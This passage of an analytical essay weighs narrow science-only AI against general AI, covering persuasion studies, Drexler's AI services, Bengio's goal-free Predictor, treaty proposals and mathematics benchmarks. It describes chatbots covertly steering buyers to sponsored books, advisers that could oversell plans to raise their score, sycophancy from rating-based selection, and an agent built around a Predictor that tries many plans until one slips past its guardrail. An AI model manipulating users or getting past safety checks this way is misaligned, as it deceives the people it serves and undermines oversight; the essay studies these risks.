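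Hackenburg and colleagues also tested where the AI's advantage came from. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come more from the volume of information than from special insight into the listener. If so, removing human models might reduce an AI's power to persuade less than supporters of restricted AI hope, at least on subjects it knows well.

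Sellers can use this ability to promote products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using either a search engine or a chatbot. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. When a chatbot promoted those books, 61.2% did, and most people didn't notice the steering. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

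Buyers will thus pay more than the social value of persuasion but less than that of research. A publisher would pay well for the extra sales, but the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so there was no reason to expect readers to be better off with them. Much of the publisher's gain also comes from sales that rivals lose. If two political campaigns both pay for a persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. A wage bill includes all this work at full price, even though society would lose less than the buyers would from giving up some of it.

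### Public money for science

Supporters of science-focused AI can accept nearly all of the argument about incentives and still reject its conclusion. Private companies will buy too little research because they capture little of its value, but the research may still be worth having. Governments already pay for basic science for this reason, and they could pay for scientific AI in the same way.

Jones and Summers' baseline result is equivalent to a return of 67% a year, which they say no individual investor can obtain but society as a whole might. They also give examples of research whose value no company could have collected. Einstein's general theory of relativity turned out to be essential to satellite navigation, and so, much later, to ride-hailing companies. Research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs led to the gene-copying method that the biotechnology industry depends on. Both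 lines of research would have failed a market test when they began.

The reply shows that weak sales don't make science a poor use of AI, but it gives less support to restricting AI to science. A government that pays for discoveries can buy them from the developer of a general-purpose model, who has a cost advantage. Suppose a restricted system and a general one are equally good at science and each cost $10 billion to train. The restricted system's developer must recover the whole sum from science, while the general system's developer can recover most of it from office customers and charge less for scientific work. A subsidy would help restricted AI only if the government tied the money to the restriction itself and paid extra for safety.

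Public funding would not reduce the demand for general help either. Companies would still build assistants for the rest of the wage bill, and those assistants would contain the human models that the restriction was meant to avoid. Shah argued similarly in his comment that giving up performance makes sense only if nobody builds the more useful systems before researchers have solved the problems with human models. He saw two ways that could happen, either through very strong global coordination or through a single developer that gets far ahead and then stops everyone else. He doubted the second, as he did in his conversation with Garrabrant, because the AI would have to help its owners take control without being able to consider how people would respond. He admitted that he had little beyond intuition to support that judgment.

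## The view that AI should stay broad and be limited in other ways

If buyers insist on broad AI, developers could supply it and try to make it safe by limiting something other than its subject matter. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would limit how much any one system tries to do. Yoshua Bengio would build a system that knows about everything, including people, but has no goals. Both proposals keep the models of people that STEM AI would leave out, so they could serve far more of the market.

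### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large enough collection of AI services could do anything a single all-purpose agent could do, at or above human level. The AI systems people use for translation, image recognition and driving directions are services in Drexler's sense. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. The agents that worry Drexler would pursue open-ended goals for as long as they exist.

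A service can draw on broad knowledge and still perform only one task. Drexler's example is a translation system that has learned psychology, history and chemistry from an enormous range of texts, because all of them improve its translations, but that still only turns one text into another. The collection of services as a whole stays general because one of them develops new services.

His main worked case is engineering design. To design a battery factory, for example, a manager would tell a conversational service what she wants to make, how much of it and where. A second service would turn her description into a technical specification and return questions. A third would generate layouts, simulate each one and score it against the specification and against constraints she never mentioned, such as keeping workers away from solvent fumes. Other services, built separately, would look for faults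 in the leading designs or propose rival ones. The manager would then choose among several options with different costs, capacities and risks.

Suppose no existing service can inspect the coating on the battery's electrodes. A development service finds out what the manager needs, then builds, tests and delivers an inspection system. The inspector does not modify itself. Its data go back to the developers, who also receive data from other factories and later release a better version. Once the plant is running, control systems make the decisions that cannot wait for a person, while the manager decides whether to add a production line. None of the systems has the job of making the factory succeed. Drexler also expects efficiency to keep them on task, because work outside their tasks wastes computing power.

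Advice is a harder case because an adviser can affect the world through the person it advises. Drexler would train advisers to find the plan with the best result *if the client follows it*. Suppose plan A would earn the factory $10 million and the manager is 50% likely to adopt it, while plan B would earn $8 million and she is 90% likely to adopt it. An adviser trained on what actually happens would recommend B, which has an expected value of $7.2 million against $5 million for A, and it could score higher by overselling the plan. Under Drexler's rule, the adviser would recommend A, and overselling it would not raise its score.

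Drexler admits that if developers compete on how much people like their systems' output, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful. In the e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, a chatbot steered most people to sponsored titles, which gives some idea of what sellers could gain.

### The pull toward agents

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman agent. But he thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

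Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To write his response, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Similarly, changing a factory's drying ovens might affect its floor plan, staffing and choice of supplier, and something has to consider all of these together. Engineers could define what each service does and how it passes work to the next, but Ngo expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to perform better. If many services need the same abilities, merging them would also be cheaper.

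A service that combines other services for any new task would need broad knowledge, great skill at planning and perhaps a very long time to carry out its plans. It would be close to the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

The economic argument for removing people from the process comes from the writer Gwern Branwen. His target in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is Karnofsky's older idea of AI as a tool that, like Google Maps, makes a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If human review takes up a share h of the original time and AI does everything else s times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of

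1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

which can never exceed 1 / h. Suppose that redesigning a production line takes nine days of calculation and one day of review. If AI does the calculation 90 times faster, the job takes 1.1 days, and the reviewer accounts for 91% of it. A rival that skips the review finishes 11 times sooner.

Drexler accepts this for decisions such as missile defence and financial trading, where speed is critical. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more, and a person with a list of excellent options can choose quickly if necessary. In medical research, law and ethics require human oversight. A day's review is also a minor delay for a factory that will run for 20 years, though it would be a serious one if the production line needed changing every hour.

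Ngo doubts that humans would keep a role even in setting strategy. He argues that once a chief executive cannot improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to have one. Its narrow AI systems could then merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

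Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its own actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to use outside software. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is stronger against Karnofsky's tool than against Drexler's services, because Drexler allows a service to be an agent if its task is bounded. For example, a laboratory service could choose its own next experiment and stop when its budget ran out.

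A short essay, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way an adviser could become an agent. If the manager asks a planning tool for the best way to run her factory, the tool itself may be the most capable resource she has. The best plan could then be to put the tool in charge, and she would make it an agent by following that plan.

Drexler concedes much of this. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. A collection of services that can build anything could also build a dangerous agent, and he expects someone to do so unless others actively prevent it. He hopes people will by then have powerful services for security and monitoring. Whether they do depends on which services are developed first. Services that help people make wise decisions may need more general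 reasoning than those that design weapons, and so may come later.

### One model in many roles

Four years after the report, Drexler applied his model to large language models, including those that also handle images. He presented it as a way to help researchers consider a wider range of risks and solutions, and said he assumed that concerns about agents are important.

Today's products only partly match Drexler's picture. In 2019 he expected developers to build broad systems by combining distinct, fairly specialised ones. Companies now sell general-purpose models that translate, write code or review contracts as instructed, so Ngo's point about merging shared abilities has held up better. But Drexler defines a service by what it does, not by how developers build it, and one model can fill many bounded roles. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's alignment experiments come close to his scheme because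 they gave agents built on one general model a set problem and a time limit.

Drexler relies on services that check one another, and he considers diversity among them essential. Using one model for everything weakens this safeguard. If the same model designs a factory and reviews the design, it may miss the same fire hazard both times.

Companies are also moving away from bounded tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the leading developers as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost everything people do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them.

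### A predictor without goals

Bengio would remove an AI system's goals instead of dividing up its tasks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, to develop Scientist AI. He and his colleagues hope it will help scientists with research, check the actions of other AI systems and make it safer to build more advanced AI.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the fullest safety argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace much of the danger to two common training methods. Models that learn to continue human text may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like, which encourages the models to influence people instead of informing them.

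The first proposed remedy, contextualisation, changes the training data. Software would label direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. It would treat the truth of that claim as a separate unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

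Suppose the system gives a solvent a 50% chance of being safe, and the supplier then says it is safe. If suppliers say this of 95% of safe solvents and 60% of unsafe ones, the statement raises the probability only to 61%. If the solvent then passes a laboratory test that 95% of safe solvents and only 5% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to about 97%. A model that imitates suppliers would learn mainly that they tend to call their solvents safe.

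A component called the Predictor makes these estimates. It approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given some initial assumptions and all the data, because no computer could calculate this exactly for so many statements. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. People can then inspect the reasons for an answer.

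The second remedy is consequence-invariant training, under which developers must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after publication, they would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues propose that developers choose between versions using only data fixed before training. The bank's failure could enter the data for a later training run, but only as one more event to explain. The Predictor could still predict the effects of publishing a forecast.

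This rule has a commercial drawback because it forbids choosing a Predictor by its users' ratings, and companies often improve products by keeping the versions that customers like best. A company that followed the rule would lose one way of making an assistant pleasant to use, but it would also remove one cause of sycophancy.

The guardrail is a check before the system releases an answer or takes an action. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead, p, and if it holds back, q. The system holds back when

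log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block it. The same check can screen actions proposed by a separate, untrusted agent.

### What the safety bound covers

Even with these precautions, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would cause a specified harm with a probability above a set limit. In simplified notation, their main theorem is

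probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If R were 1% and C were 10, it could be as high as 10%.

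The theorem is therefore reassuring only if both R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments that they are. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently over many questions. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 independent checks, each with a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving it, its chance of passing them all would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But the checks might not be independent, since one mistaken belief about a chemical could make all 20 fail together. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful outcomes and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. Testing either argument properly would require a trained Predictor.

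The bound concerns hidden goals in a single Predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, so if the data contained no evidence that a new material was toxic, even a perfect Predictor would miss the hazard.

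Much of the engineering is unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm. They argue that the Predictor could be as capable as an ordinary language model given the same data and computing power, but they do not test whether current training methods would achieve this. Their design also does not start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training, which would make it harder to keep up with rivals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that converting an existing model could at least provide early evidence about safety and accuracy.

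### Which tasks come back

Drexler's services would do nearly all the work that STEM AI excludes. The Predictor would do the part of that work that consists of understanding people, but someone would have to act on its findings.

| Task that STEM AI gives up | Drexler's services | The Predictor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and negotiation | Can do both, including in harmful ways | Forecasts how a person would respond to an offer |
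| Management | Prepare options, allocate work and monitor results; people keep the strategic decisions | Forecasts how staff would respond to a change |
| Teaching | Can teach a lesson and adapt it to the pupil | Estimates why a pupil made a mistake |
| Open-ended assistance | Interpret a vague request, ask questions and do the work | Estimates what the user probably meant |
| Aligning later AI systems | Can help with research and testing | Can assess hypotheses and flag dangerous actions |

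In a business, the Predictor would resemble an excellent analyst who never acts on the analysis. This would be valuable, but employers pay most of their wages to people who also carry out the work.

An AI broad enough to do these tasks would model the people who check its work, which means giving up the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant valued. Garrabrant also doubted that anyone could tell whether such a system was being manipulative. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on a training process that gives the system no reason to manipulate anyone, rather than inspecting its thoughts alone.

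### An agent built around the Predictor

Buyers who want the work done could turn the Predictor into an agent with a short program. The program would query the Predictor to find which of a thousand possible actions is most likely to raise a factory's profit, carry out that action, record the result and repeat. The whole system would then pursue profit even though the Predictor itself still had no goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be an agent even when its Predictor is not.

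This agent would be safer in some ways than one that learned its goals from human text. People could read the code that defines its goal, and if training had worked, the Predictor would have no hidden plan of its own. The owner could still choose a bad goal or leave an important harm off the guardrail's list.

Searching for profitable actions also makes it more likely that a harmful plan will get past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000. It would almost certainly stop a person who proposed a single harmful plan, but a program that tried 10,000 different ones would get about ten past it, and would choose one of those if it had the highest expected profit. The engineers judging the transit system faced the same problem.

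Stricter thresholds would help, and so would Drexler's limits on tasks and resources, since a program with less time and computing power can try fewer plans. But these safeguards are outside the Predictor, which would answer questions about profit just as well without them. An owner who found them too costly could remove them.

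## The view that narrow AI must be secured by law or treaty

People who hold this view expect owners to remove costly safeguards and buyers to choose the more general system whenever they can. They accept most of the argument about wages and profits. They conclude that narrow AI will prevail only if governments forbid or penalise the alternatives.

On this view, demand depends partly on what the law permits. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting chemicals. People still wanted refrigerators, and manufacturers built them with other coolants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes this law among its precedents.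 Similarly, the US wage bill indicates what employers might spend on AI if companies could sell every kind. If nobody could sell an autonomous office agent, some of that money would go to narrower tools and the rest would stay in wages. The comparison is limited because the new coolants did the same job as the old ones, whereas a model of protein structures cannot answer a customer's email.

Rules could also help developers who want to slow down. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which a company that fears the technology gains little by stopping alone. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. A binding rule would let each company hold back without losing customers to rivals. Shah thought that giving up performance would make sense if global coordination were strong enough,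 which supporters of this view want to achieve.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many subjects and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building it and to encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. For example, AlphaFold is very competent but narrow, a self-driving car acts independently but only drives, and a chatbot whose user checks every step is general but has little autonomy.

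Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, speed up scientific discovery, enhance education and improve democratic processes. The last two depend on understanding people, so his category is much wider than domain-restricted AI. He would allow an assistant that models its users well as long as it did not combine high autonomy with superhuman intelligence. As with Drexler's services, this would preserve much of the market that STEM AI gives up, but it would also preserve the AI's models of people.

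A general AI tool that needs a human supervisor would not preserve the whole market. Aguirre thinks companies are racing toward AGI to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour. A supervised tool still requires at least one worker. It also lacks only autonomy to be AGI, and a short program can supply that, as it could for Bengio's Predictor. A narrow system is probably harder to convert, because a few lines of code can't add knowledge of every other subject.

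Aguirre proposes four kinds of measure. Governments would require developers to report how much computing power they use, and would cap the amount used to train AI and to run it. They would make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning the developers would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, and would give makers of more limited systems safe harbours from that liability. They would also regulate more capable systems more heavily.

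Liability is the clearest example of a rule that could change which product a company prefers. Suppose a general system would earn its maker $10 billion but has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, while a narrow system would earn $4 billion safely. Without liability, the company builds the general one. Under strict liability, the expected damage of $10 billion cancels the profit, so the narrow system is more profitable. But a company with only $40 billion in assets cannot pay $200 billion. Its expected payment is $2 billion, which leaves an expected profit of $8 billion from the general system, twice that of the narrow one. Liability therefore works poorly for the largest disasters, which is a reason to have caps as well.

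### How the draft treaty treats a protein model

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would limit training mainly by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. None of the agreement's fifteen articles mentions protein-structure models, so how it treated such a model would depend first on the size of the training run.

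| Computation used to train the protein model | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and gets written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A ban, unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception and oversees the training |

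Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the first threshold in about a week and the second in about two years. The second threshold is slightly below the computation used for leading models in August 2025.

The model's purpose matters in two articles. Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception can allow training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or create a presumption of approval below it. Protein prediction could plausibly qualify as medical technology, but its developers would have no right to an exception. Article VIII says that research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples of such research include drug discovery, materials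 science and climate modelling.

Researchers would still need approval to use a new training method on a large model, even if they were free to study it. If a university team invented a better way to train protein models, it could use the method freely in small experiments, but above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP it would have to wait until the technical body added the method to its list of approved techniques. If the method also greatly reduced the computation needed to train general models, the technical body could restrict the research itself. Methods do spread between fields. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a better way to translate text, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

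An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for an exception. Under that version, a training run between the two thresholds counted as approved if no reply came within 30 days. The newer draft gives the United States and China a veto over exceptions and requires inspectors from both to approve each such run. A European drug company might then need the consent of two governments whose companies compete with it.

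The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing general models, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, but would cap further training of them at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Office customers could therefore keep their assistants. Narrow systems would gain an advantage mainly because developers could still get permission to make them much larger.

This arrangement depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that more capable models would require more invasive controls. In 2026, agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments were already devising and testing new training methods, although only for well-measured safety problems.

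### Checking that a narrow model is narrow

A limit on computation restricts a model's size but not its subject. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use computation as a substitute. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic to help tell whether its chips are training a model or running one, but those measurements would not reveal what the model was learning. Two training runs of the same size, one on crystal structures and the other on web pages, could look identical from outside the building.

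Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training runs themselves, and the draft gives them supervised access to all the code and data for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. This should expose a developer who claims to be studying crystals but is training on millions of novels. A drug company might object to showing unpublished results to foreign officials, even though the draft requires a record of their access and forbids them to take data away. The draft also proposes placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Developers of a very capable science system would be obvious candidates.

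Inspecting a model's training data does not establish what the model has learned. An inspector can confirm what data went into a chemistry model, but the model may still have learned about people, because scientific writing contains traces of the people who produced it. How well developers can filter out those traces is a separate technical question.

Later training could also widen a model that was narrow at first. Under the draft, anyone could train an existing model further without approval if the run used less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 10 billion parameters could therefore train on about 167 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels, before anyone had to report it. A science model might learn less from this text than a general model would, because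 it would start with little knowledge of everyday life. But its owners could not promise that it would stay narrow after they had released it for others to modify.

Another difficulty is that training methods keep improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in four years. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this trend. If they failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and a harmless protein model that the old limits allowed might need a special exception under the new ones.

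None of these checks would catch someone who turned a tool into an agent with a short program, because doing so requires no further training. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run AI might limit how fast such a program could work, but enforcing it would mean monitoring ordinary use as well as training.

### Public support and voluntary pauses

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute organised in October, shows that a ban has wide support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. A comment on a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll in which only 5% of respondents supported fast,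 unregulated development. Many of the other 95% may use general assistants at work, but people can buy a product under existing rules and still want different rules.

The statement gives narrow AI only limited help. Its preamble contrasts AI tools that could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" with superintelligence, which would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the proposed ban, a system that was superhuman only in chemistry would remain legal, but so would a general agent that did most office work as well as an average employee. Chemistry systems would therefore face the same commercial competition as before. Signatures also do not bind companies. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed a letter the same institute circulated in 2023 calling for a six-month halt to AI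 training.

In 2026 some leading laboratories paused work on general models or withheld them, and some of their leaders called for a slower pace. This counts against the simplest version of the commercial argument, in which companies always release the most profitable system they can build. But the laboratories did not build science-only models in place of the general ones. The pauses therefore fit the claim that laboratories will not turn to narrow AI without a rule, but they are a weak test of it, because a laboratory that expects to resume in a few weeks has little reason to redesign its product and too little time to do so.

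### What the rules would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the US lead, risk leaking secrets and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still favor the treaty because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than that could accept the rest of their argument and still reject the treaty.

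The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant problems and other safeguards are in place. If Amodei is right about how quickly powerful general AI could advance medicine, a long halt would lead to many deaths that could have been prevented. There would be far fewer of these deaths if narrow systems could make most of the same discoveries.

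Countries that refuse to sign are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition they propose would therefore deny AI chips to countries outside it and impose sanctions on violators. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence. Enforcing the treaty this way could start a war, especially if the evidence against the accused country were uncertain.

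Successful restrictions would also increase the reward for cheating. One more general system gives its owner only a small advantage when every country has advanced general AI, but a secret one could be worth far more, commercially and perhaps militarily, if all the others were limited to narrow tools and ageing assistants. The draft relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers to find secret projects. Scher and colleagues expect large efforts to be noticeable but concede that a few researchers with common hardware might be harder to detect.

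Despite these difficulties, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, prefer an internationally coordinated halt to the three alternatives they consider. They describe it as hard to implement, incomplete as a strategy and slow to deliver AI's benefits. But in their judgment, the risk of losing control of AI is low under a halt, moderate if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high under either a US national project or light regulation. On the lack of political support, MIRI's *Summary* replies that many policies gain support suddenly, after a crisis or a change in public opinion. That is true of some policies, but it doesn't indicate when a halt might become possible.

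Regulators would also have to decide which systems count as narrow. The draft lists "scientific discovery" beside medical diagnosis as a specific application, but it exempts research only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward superintelligence. AlphaFold easily meets that condition. A system that could do original work across physics, chemistry and engineering might not, particularly if regulators agreed with Bensinger that such reasoning carries over to every other subject. Hubinger's hope for a decisive strategic advantage depends on this broader kind of system, so the treaty could well forbid the STEM AI he had in mind, even though it would protect AlphaFold and its successors.

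## Whether general models have overtaken specialist systems in mathematics and science

Whatever the law allowed, a restricted system would have to be good at science. If general-purpose models already do science better than systems built for it, a restricted system would lose customers even in its own field, and its makers could offer only safety as a reason to choose it. If specialist systems are still ahead, scientists may lose little by using one limited to science.

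The answer depends on what counts as a specialist. Developers can specialise a system in several ways, and each way has different costs.

| Design | Example | Who pays for the basic training | Does it model people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist architecture | AlphaFold | The developer of that one system | Hardly at all |
| General model tuned for science | A general model with extra training on mathematics problems | Mostly the general model's other customers | Yes |
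| General model offered only for science | A general model whose owner blocks all other questions | Mostly the general model's other customers | Yes |
| STEM AI | No leading laboratory has announced one | Science customers alone | It is meant not to |

A contest win by a tuned general model is partly evidence that general training helps, because the model learned much of what it knows before the tuning. A STEM AI would have to match such models without that general training.

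### The mathematical olympiad

The comparison is clearest in mathematics, because specialist and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialist systems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. During training it attempted many problems, and each proof that Lean accepted made it more likely to use similar steps later. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that works out the geometric consequences of a figure. People translated the contest problems into formal language beforehand. The systems solved four of the six problems,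 enough for a silver medal, but they took two to three days, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). They were not purely specialist, because DeepMind used Gemini, its general model, to turn ordinary problems into Lean exercises for AlphaProof.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how a three-person team prepared OpenAI's entry in two months. The team used general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. It did not use formal proof tools. The model did not solve the sixth problem and indicated this in its response.

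| Year | System | Method | Points out of 42 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal proof, after people translated the problems | 28 | Two to three days |
| 2025 | General models from OpenAI and DeepMind | Ordinary language | 35, exactly the gold threshold | Nine hours in two sessions |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 | A fixed deadline |

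Formal proof has a great advantage in training because the proof checker Lean rejects false steps. But a system that works only in Lean can draw only on mathematics written in Lean, which in 2025 was a small part of all written mathematics. Once developers could grade proofs written in ordinary language well enough to train on them, the larger supply of material seems to have outweighed the less reliable feedback.

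By 2026 the contest could no longer show whether general or specialist systems were better. A system from Huawei also got full marks from the official graders, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that an investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, including one from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. These scores are weaker evidence because agents based on Claude graded them.

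### Unsolved problems

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

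Claims about unsolved problems need more caution, because nobody has an answer to compare them with. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

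The claims became more substantial in 2026. In February OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by experts. After expert feedback the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected one that it had been confident about. Researchers had also sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments. In May OpenAI shared a disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures, and in August its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

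On 6 October 2026, OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, then its most expensive public service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis of the release, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case. Most of the others were general proofs.

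Checking has been much slower than production. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported 42% in late November, while Quanta Magazine puts the share closer to a third.

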